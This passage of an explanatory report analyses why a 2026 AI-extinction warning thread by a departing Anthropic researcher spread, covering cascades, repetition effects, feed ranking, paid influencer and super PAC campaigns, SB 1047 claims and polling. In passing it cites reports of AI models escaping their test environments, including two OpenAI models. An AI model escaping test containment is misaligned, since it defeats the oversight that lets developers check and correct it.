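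paddo credits the colleagues. When earlier researchers resigned, their former employers mostly stayed silent, whereas this time senior staff agreed in public within hours. The order of events fits this explanation. The identification numbers that X gives to posts encode the time of posting, and they put Hubinger's endorsement about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. That was early enough to affect most of the spread, though without hourly counts nobody outside X can tell whether the growth sped up afterwards.

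Lichtenberg adds that the public had become angry about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI depends on. Opposition to them became a majority view in polls in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. But the polls covered electricity and construction, and nobody has shown that the people who shared the thread objected to data centres.

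According to Gizmodo, Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases in which AI models had escaped their test environments. These incidents made it easier to imagine a system that nobody could control. The publicity was also well timed. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this as a sign that Coxon had briefed the press in advance, which is common. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes much further, alleging an organised campaign.

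By Lichtenberg's account, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* did not produce a reaction comparable to the one to Coxon's thread. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, it followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test, and the public had already turned against data centres. Insider support, timing and public anger were therefore not enough, at least for a cautious statement that asked for government help with technical tools. Coxon's thread came from one identifiable person who had just given up a job. It made a blunt claim about death, and a senior colleague agreed and added a number. That combination probably helped, but this is a guess based on very few cases.

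Chance may also account for much of the difference in how widely claims spread. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants, split into eight groups, saw how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs seldom failed completely and the worst seldom won, but most songs could do very well in one group and poorly in another. The experiment was about music, but X also shows people what is already popular.

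A small advantage can also produce an enormous difference in reach. Suppose that each view of a post leads, through reposts and recommendations, to an average of r further views, with r below 1. Then:

total views = initial views/(1 − r)

As a hypothetical example, if every 1,000 views of a post lead to another 900, its total views will be 10 times its initial audience. If they lead to another 996, the total will be 250 times the initial audience. So a post with 28 times as many views as Leike's need not have been 28 times as convincing or have started with 28 times as many readers.

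### What a view count leaves out

One user can add several views to a post's count, yet news reports often treated views as people. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Goertzel wrote that more than 100 million people had read them within a day. A view also doesn't show agreement, since a user may scroll past a post or open it to mock it. Lichtenberg nevertheless treated the views as 100 million accounts "telling us that the window is open", meaning that a once-fringe opinion had become acceptable in politics.

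The figure of 169 million views also covers only the first post, which mentions neither extinction nor a ban. Readers had to open the thread or see news coverage to learn about either. About one view in 214 led to a like, and a like can express sympathy for someone who resigned or belief in a forecast. To find out whether the thread changed minds, researchers have to survey people who may never have seen it. The count does show that the subject became hard for politicians to ignore, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported their alarm within three days.

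Counting posts instead of views can overstate how far a claim has spread. X blamed Chinese bots for some of the anger over data centres. In *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, Stan (2026) reported that a Clemson University researcher checked the accounts and found that most had received no likes, replies or reposts.

### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible because people repeat it more often. The name comes from a finding in psychology that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily think of examples. Someone who has heard about rogue AI every day for a week can think of examples at once.

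Kuran and Sunstein argued that two motives drive a cascade. One is informational, since people who know little about a subject reasonably take other people's concern as a sign that something is wrong. The other is reputational, since people may express a concern they do not feel, or hide a doubt, to stay in favour with those around them. Each person who speaks up for either reason makes the claim more familiar and riskier to question. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a striking case.

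Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. In the late 1970s, residents' fears became national news, the government moved families out, and Congress passed a law to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to health was much weaker than the reaction implied, but they accepted that a cascade can do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem. The process spreads true claims as well as false ones, because it depends on how often people hear a claim and what they gain by repeating it. Calling the reaction to Coxon a cascade therefore doesn't show whether he was right, and neither does its size.

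Dismissals can spread the same way. A person who hears every day that AI risk is "hype" or "regulatory capture" may come to treat this as common knowledge without having seen any evidence. Claims about Coxon himself also spread. Some critics said he had spent six weeks at Anthropic, but according to Constantin it was roughly four months. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's forecast but calls such claims about his time there lies, and suspects that some came from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

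Concern for reputation can also lead people to hide a belief for years. If Coxon is right that senior staff toned down their fears in public, this concern at first weakened the warning. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called what followed a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept quiet speak up because others have done so. In that case, the public learned from the replies what insiders had thought all along. This is different from people adopting a belief because it has become popular, although the two look the same online.

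### When people copy and stop using their own evidence

An information cascade occurs when people copy the visible choices of others and stop using their own evidence. In the standard model, which economists published in 1992, cascades can form even when people are rational and face no social pressure.

Suppose people choose one at a time between answers A and B, which are equally likely to be right at the start. Each person receives a private clue that is right two times in three. They can see earlier people's choices but not their clues, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue. The first person chooses the answer their clue indicates. The second does too, because if their clue disagrees with the first choice, the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two clues.

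Suppose that both chose A and the third person's clue indicates B. If A is right, the probability of two clues for A and one for B, in that order, is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. If B is right, it is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27. A is twice as likely, so the third person chooses A despite their own clue. They would also have chosen A if their clue had indicated A, so the fourth person learns nothing from their choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

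| First two clues | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone afterwards chooses the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone afterwards chooses the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The clues cancel out and the third person starts afresh |

Each pair has a 4/9 chance of starting a correct cascade and a 1/9 chance of starting a wrong one, so one in five cascades is wrong. If a pair starts neither, the next pair faces the same odds, so this share stays the same. By the tenth person, a cascade has begun 98% of the time.

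Following the crowd is sensible for each person, since anyone relying on their own clue alone would be wrong one time in three. But the group wastes nearly all its information. If 101 people pooled their clues, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In a cascade, the agreement of a thousand people is no stronger evidence than the two matching choices that started it, so an onlooker should be only 80% confident. The consensus is also easy to upset. If somebody publishes one more clue and it indicates B, the next person whose own clue indicates B faces a tie again and will follow their own clue.

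Laboratory tests partly support the model. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess which of two urns a ball came from, using clues that were also right two times in three. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the model predicted them. But in 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments and found that people trust their own clue too much. On average, they went against it only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although they should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. People may therefore copy less than the model predicts. These experiments used urns and small payments, and were not about AI.

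The model fits some reactions to the thread better than others. Someone who knows nothing about AI and shares the post because 100,000 others have adds no evidence about extinction. Hubinger and Marks had observed models and colleagues firsthand, so they weren't merely repeating Coxon. Their evidence still overlaps a good deal with his because all three worked at the same company. A newspaper article that quotes all three repeats their statements without adding new evidence.

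### Repetition and belief

Psychologists have found that repetition alone can make a statement more believable, which they call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar sentence easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign that it is true. The research below used trivia and news stories, so applying it to AI risk is an inference.

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the original experiment in 1977. On three occasions, two weeks apart, students rated how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true. Twenty of the statements appeared each time. The ratings of these repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the new ones did not.

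Later studies show that the effect is reliable but modest. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), a preregistered study by Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr, analysed the answers of 567 people. On a seven-point scale for truth, they rated repeated statements 4.52 on average and new ones 4.14. The effect shrank over a month, although earlier work had suggested that it was about as large after weeks as after minutes. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people some statements as many as 27 times. Belief kept rising, but the second exposure raised it most and each later one added less.

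Repetition also has limits. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found that seeing a false news headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even if it contradicted their politics. Repetition did not raise the ratings of a statement as absurd as "the Earth is a perfect square". In other experiments, people who knew the relevant facts were much less susceptible to the effect if they had to judge a statement's accuracy when they first saw it.

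Whether repetition makes "AI could kill everyone" more believable may therefore depend on how absurd the listener finds it to begin with. Repetition should have little effect on someone who thinks the idea is as silly as a square Earth, and somewhat more on someone who has no opinion. Nobody can look up whether the forecast is true, so one of the usual protections, checking the claim, is unavailable. The same applies to "AI is only a tool" and other dismissals that sound plausible and are hard to check. In either case, an effect of 0.38 points on a seven-point scale would push some undecided people slightly towards the claim, but would not turn a confident sceptic into a believer.

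### Wording and ranking systems

Other researchers study what makes people share a claim, not just believe it. William Brady and colleagues (2017) examined 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "hate". Messages got about 20% more retweets for each such word they contained.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged this result in 2021. They tried the same method on several other sets of messages and found it did not reliably predict retweets. As a check, they also tested an absurd theory, that people share messages with more of the letters X, Y and Z, and it performed about as well. Brady and Jay Van Bavel answered with a larger pooled analysis, which found a smaller but still positive association. The effect may exist, but observational data of this kind cannot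 show that changing a word would change how far a message spreads.

Even the original figure of 20% per word would explain little of the response to Coxon's post. At that rate, his post would have needed about 18 more moral and emotional words than Leike's to get 28 times the response, and his first post has fewer than 50 words in total. Sharma's phrase about a world in peril was also alarming.

Falsehood can also help a story spread. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories shared by some three million people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, and found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. But they used only stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. A forecast of extinction has no such rating, and its popularity does not show that it is false.

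Platforms influence what people see by ranking posts. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared users of Twitter's ranked feed with a random group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking gave the mainstream political right a larger boost than the left. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of feed for about 800 users in early 2023. Ranking favoured angry political posts that attacked the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

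Changing what people see does not necessarily change what they think. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and switched a random part of each group to a chronological feed. After three months, they found no significant effect on how polarised the participants were. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily altered its normal ranking during the study, which makes the result harder to interpret. None of this research was about AI risk, and X has changed its ranking since 2023. Only X's own records could show how much of Coxon's reach came from its recommendations.

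### Whose posts about AI layoffs get a response

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) measures attention in a debate about AI, though the subject is jobs. Bose compared posts that stress productivity and opportunity ("capital") with posts that stress job losses ("labour"), choosing ten accounts for each side. The capital accounts included Sam Altman and Google's head, Sundar Pichai, while the labour accounts belonged largely to journalists and technology critics. Each post's score was its likes, plus twice its reposts, plus 1.5 times its quotations.

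The capital side's average score was 3.12 times as high in 96 posts collected from these accounts in May 2026. Bose then combined a larger collection from the accounts with posts found by searching for phrases such as "AI took my job", making 763 in all, and the ratio was 4.18. The 392 posts from an initial phrase search showed no significant difference. The result also did not appear in 647 posts from Reddit, where people follow topics more than famous individuals.

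An obvious explanation is that executives have more followers. Bose reports that the advantage was still 2.69 after adjusting for this, but the adjustment is very weak because it divides each score by the logarithm of the follower count. The capital posts came from accounts with an average of 6.75 million followers and the labour posts from accounts with an average of 725,000. That is a ninefold difference, but the logarithms differ by only about 17%. Dividing the average scores by the average follower counts reverses the result, with labour posts getting about three times as much response per follower. However, this comparison unfairly favours the labour posts, because large accounts usually get less response per follower.

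The average of 725,000 is exactly the follower count of the largest labour account, which belongs to the journalist Trung Phan. An average can equal the highest value only if all the values are the same, so either every labour post in that part of the analysis came from his account or the follower figures contain an error. The study also measures how users responded to posts and provides little information about how X ranked them. It is therefore reasonable evidence that famous executives get more likes and reposts than their critics, but not that X favours the executives' side of the argument.

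## Paid and organised campaigns on both sides

Some posts appear because somebody paid for or requested them. In the weeks after Jacob Coxon's thread, people who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings accused each other of running organised campaigns. People in an organised campaign follow a common plan and share money, instructions or prepared material, whereas people who agree spontaneously reach the same conclusion separately, often because they have read the same news.

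A reader who learns of a campaign should stop counting fifty similar posts as fifty independent opinions. The campaign's message may still be true, because organisers can pay people to say true things, and many participants would say the same without pay.

### What can reveal a campaign

| Evidence | What it suggests | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Somebody had the means and a reason to organise | Donors often fund people who already agree with them |
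| Shared wording | The posts have a common source | People copy popular posts and press releases |
| Timing | The accounts responded to a signal | Everybody saw the same news |
| Undisclosed payment | Somebody bought particular posts | The payment was for other work |

The strength of evidence for a campaign, like that of a speaker's testimony, depends on how much more likely the evidence is with a campaign than without one. In an example with invented numbers, an onlooker starts with a 30% estimate that a group of accounts is coordinated. If the accounts all post about AI in the week after a sensational resignation, that is perhaps 95% likely with coordination and 90% likely without it, so the estimate rises only to 31%. If instead several of them make the same odd factual mistake within an hour, that might be 20 times more likely with coordination, which would raise the estimate from 30%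 to about 90%.

More than a dozen conservative influencers posted against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities in the wording of their posts and thought they hinted at a "coordinated-yet-slapdash effort". Similar wording is better evidence of coordination than similar timing, but it does not show who supplied the words or whether anyone paid for them.

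### Political committees

In American elections, much of the campaign money passes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Other groups, often nonprofits, can spend on elections without naming their donors, and critics call this dark money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given a total of over $180 million to both kinds of group before the midterms. That includes money from Anthropic as well as from its opponents.

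The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff.

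Leading the Future also has a nonprofit ally, Build American AI. In November 2025, CNBC reported a $10 million advertising campaign by the group. The news site The Intercept found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. If the filings name only those companies, the public cannot see who finally received the money. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

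Public First, the main network on the safety side, wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Anthropic's gift can still free up the nonprofit's other funds for campaigning.

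Some people who fund "pro-safety" politics worry mainly about things other than extinction. Guardrails Alliance draws support from AI employees and teachers' unions, and a former member of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls these two groups populists because they object more to who controls the technology than to the technology itself.

The industry side spent less on candidates than its opponents. Gage counted $27.9 million from committees that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from the safety and populist committees in FEC records up to 6 November. Her figures come from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, openly criticises Leading the Future, but anyone can check the filings behind the tracker.

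Stan gives a total of $79 million for both sides, compared with Gage's $72.3 million. Estimates of what Leading the Future's network spent on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million in FEC records to $4.8 million in press reports. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put industry spending on candidates at over $29 million and warned that this figure excludes dark-money groups. The filings therefore cannot show which side spent more in total.

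Much of this money did not pay for arguments about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a candidate in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. Another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Both big networks have a separate arm for each party, which makes it easier to tell each party's voters what they want to hear. Sledge also found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Money spent on a candidate who will win anyway can hardly change the result, so it is more likely meant to gain goodwill.

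The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Neither this primary nor the general election in November is good evidence of what voters think about AI risk. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, but it backed Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

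### Philanthropy and sponsored videos

The safety side relied on philanthropy long before it had super PACs. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for technical research, policy groups and training for people who want to work in government. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

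Some of this money pays for media. The Future of Life Institute funds online creators, and the campaign group ControlAI sponsors YouTube videos about extinction. The charity 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy has long supported, runs its own channel and made a popular film about "AI 2027". Whichever side pays, if a video doesn't name its sponsor, viewers may mistake an advertisement for the creator's own opinion and fail to allow for the sponsor's interests.

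Critics see this network as a political machine. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares safety experts with the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and accuses the safety experts of using government ties and media pressure to become overseers of AI. Much of its evidence is about associations. For example, it objects that METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a chief executive who has supported open borders and works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its funding from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether a model passed a test. Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators is more relevant.

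Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* asks its question from the left, where people usually suspect the AI industry itself. In October 2025, David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates secretly serve their own interests or those of billionaires. AI safety groups told TechCrunch, for *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that the allegations were an attempt to intimidate critics. They had some reason to feel intimidated, because OpenAI had subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, demanding documents about their funding and contacts.

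### Paid creators

The most detailed evidence of hidden payments concerns the industry side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles about AI. It traced at least two dozen campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators based on how many people click a link or sign up.

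The investigation relied on the links in the posts. Each link sent readers almost instantly through an intermediate address, which carried a code for the creator and the campaign, before they reached the article. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming Urban Legend as the source of the visitor. In an archived copy of its terms, the company promised creators fees for visits and sign-ups that it tracked. More than 8,000 posts used the intermediate address, most of them in campaigns unrelated to AI.

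The promoted articles mostly attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. Only three took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts did not mention payment, although one called itself an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Sacks. Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites that had carried promoted articles did not respond.

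This is much stronger than evidence from timing, because people who agree by chance do not share a company's tracking codes. The customers remain mostly unidentified. Nvidia gained from some of the articles, but a company can gain from a campaign that somebody else paid for. The investigation described the payments as likely, but the headline of Radauskas (2026), published the next day, presented them as fact: *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*.

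### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

In September 2026, Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks on safety advocates after Coxon resigned. He is an advocate himself and founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more oversight of AI companies and runs Model Republic, where both investigations of influencers also appeared. The Midas Project was among the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed.

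Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, but each spiked immediately after the resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, which proposed outside evaluators, probably drew attention to METR.

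Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that work for it. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen's investment firm and the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

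These findings show that well-connected people took part in the backlash, but they cannot show that anyone coordinated it. Johnston searched for posts that attacked safety advocates and then examined who had written them, so the sample included only attackers. To learn whether industry ties made a difference, a researcher would have to choose accounts by a rule that ignored their posts about AI, such as all political commentators with audiences above a certain size, and compare those with ties to those without. The categories also mix attacks with arguments that need not attack anyone, such as the one about liability law, which is an ordinary policy position.

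The spike has an obvious innocent explanation. Coxon's thread was the biggest AI story of the month, so anyone with an opinion had a reason to post. By the same test, the safety side would look coordinated too, because its supporters also posted far more that week and many have links to the same few funders. Johnston's main conclusion is that the accusation of an organised campaign fits both sides. Sacks and his co-hosts make it only against the safety side. Leading the Future campaigns openly, and after the midterms it promised "a multi-cycle effort". No one has proved that such groups directed the other accounts.

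### Two claims about SB 1047

Readers can check a campaign's claims about a bill against the bill's text. SB 1047, the California bill on the safety testing of very large models, went through several versions in 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. It required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

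In a June 2024 letter that many young companies signed, the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that the bill could send AI developers to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. TechCrunch attributed the wider rumour about jail to venture capital firms. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, denied the claim in a public reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen's firm, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, later listed it among misrepresentations of the bill.

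The claim had a basis in the text but distorted it. The June version required developers to certify their compliance to a state agency under penalty of perjury. Perjury is the crime of stating something one knows to be false, so a founder who lied about safety tests could have faced prosecution, but one who honestly failed to predict a misuse could not. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August, so anyone who repeated the claim after that was describing an earlier version of the bill.

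The other claim was that a compulsory "kill switch" would cripple open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill's first version was unclear about whose copies a developer had to be able to shut down. After people who work on open models complained, Wiener amended it to cover only models "controlled by a developer", which excludes copies on other people's computers. In August, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li nevertheless warned in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might switch off. Some of her critics pointed out that Andreessen's firm had invested in her new company, but the amended text is enough to answer her argument, whatever her motives.

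A better objection to the bill was that it might have led cautious companies not to release open models at all. It kept developers responsible for taking reasonable care over modified versions of those models, and modifying a model can remove its safety training. Eight members of Congress from California made roughly this argument when they asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill. The argument is a forecast of how companies would react, so no one can refute it from the bill's text alone.

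Newsom vetoed the bill because, he said, it singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not cite jail or kill switches as reasons. The false claims may still have helped create opposition to the bill, although nobody has measured how much.

Supporters exaggerated too, mostly about how little the bill would do. Wiener said it only asked the largest companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. The companies had promised tests, but the bill also required yearly outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue for damages. Hinton, Bengio and two other professors wrote that powerful AI systems faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. A sandwich shop needs a health permit and an AI company needed no equivalent, but AI companies could already face lawsuits for negligence. Wiener made that point to reassure critics that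 the bill would add little new liability.

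## What the public takes from the debate

Frames, repetition and paid campaigns matter in politics only if they change their audience. Reports on public opinion often confuse changes in salience (how much an issue is on people's minds), belief (whether they think a risk is real and how likely they think it is), emotion (how they feel about it) and policy support (what they want governments to do). Each can change without the others, so a message that frightens people may not change their votes or their views on regulation.

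### Belief without salience

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high. That leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who ranked it there did not expect extinction and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

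The title overstates the point, because someone whose two main issues are rent and medical bills may still care about AI. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also feel powerless. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver who worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film "Terminator" and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

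People's feelings about AI are distinct from their beliefs about it and from its salience to them. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how they felt about advances in AI. Respondents could choose several words, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Someone can feel cautious without being afraid or believing in any particular danger.

Many polls ask how "concerned" people are, which mixes emotion with belief. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* made this criticism of YouGov's question about AI and the end of the human race. Two people may both answer that they are very concerned, one because extinction seems likely and the other because it would be terrible even at odds of one in a thousand.

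### How the question affects the answer

A single poll can seem to support opposite conclusions. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of Americans taken in late September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival when asked about that danger by itself. When asked to choose the greater worry, only 33% chose autonomous AI agents that harm humanity, and 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm. A campaigner could quote the first result to show that the public fears rogue AI, and an opponent could quote the second to show that the public worries more about people misusing AI.

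Both quotations would be true. People could say they worried about everything at once when answering the first question, but had to choose when answering the second. The words "could potentially threaten" are also easy to agree with, since someone can think AI might threaten survival and still expect humanity to be fine.

Poll results also depend on the options offered. Quinnipiac offered four views of what AI companies should do: 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down, for a total of 77%. In the same week, the polling centre AP-NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 64% chose "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac's wording, unlike AP-NORC's, included a reason to stop.

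People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. Many people evidently expect both harm and benefit, so a journalist who reports only one pair of numbers can make the country look hopeful or gloomy, depending on the pair.

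Wording does not always change poll results. In 2023 YouGov worried that its question about extinction had pushed people towards alarm, because it followed one about pausing AI and assumed that AI could end humanity. YouGov changed the order and added an option to say extinction was impossible, which 10% chose. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

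### Which warnings make people act

Some campaigners doubt that warnings about extinction lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about concrete harms mobilise people better. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

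Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scores zero if people choose it as best and worst equally often. This method prevents respondents from rating every message highly, which the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments allowed.

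Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have not tested any of these explanations on AI. The first rests on terror management theory. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic findings.

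Nuclear war is a difficult case for the argument, because many people did campaign against it. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the 1983 television film "The Day After" influenced opinion about nuclear weapons, but reply that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still in living memory. If they are right, warnings about AI might become more effective after a visible accident, even if their content stays the same.

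The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, led the work, and a campaign agency and a think tank helped write the paper. All three want rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they had a strategy to recommend, and they chose the messages.

That choice could matter a lot because each theme had only three messages. One message about mental health, in which someone says an AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, particularly if they had included a remedy or a named expert.

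The scores also rank the messages only against each other. They do not show how many more people would sign a petition after reading one, because every group saw a message and nobody had to sign anything. The team's focus groups raise a further doubt about the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

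Extinction messages look more effective in other tests, but those tests measured belief. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed people articles and videos about AI and extinction, and reported that more of them named AI as a possible cause of extinction afterwards. The headlines Hoes and Gilardi tested also made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. These results are compatible with the ranking, because someone can come to believe in a danger and still prefer to write to a senator about jobs. The reach of Coxon's thread is harder to reconcile with the claim that most people shut out talk of death.

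### A framing experiment with policy questions

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, included a comparison group that read nothing, which the message test lacked. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to groups and registered their hypotheses in advance. One text described how AI could reduce energy use in buildings. Another was a warning that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Each text came in two versions, one crediting a scientist and the other the news.

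The table shows how far each text shifted the average answer, compared with the group that read nothing, on scales from −100 to 100. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5* | −29.4* |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5* |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4* |
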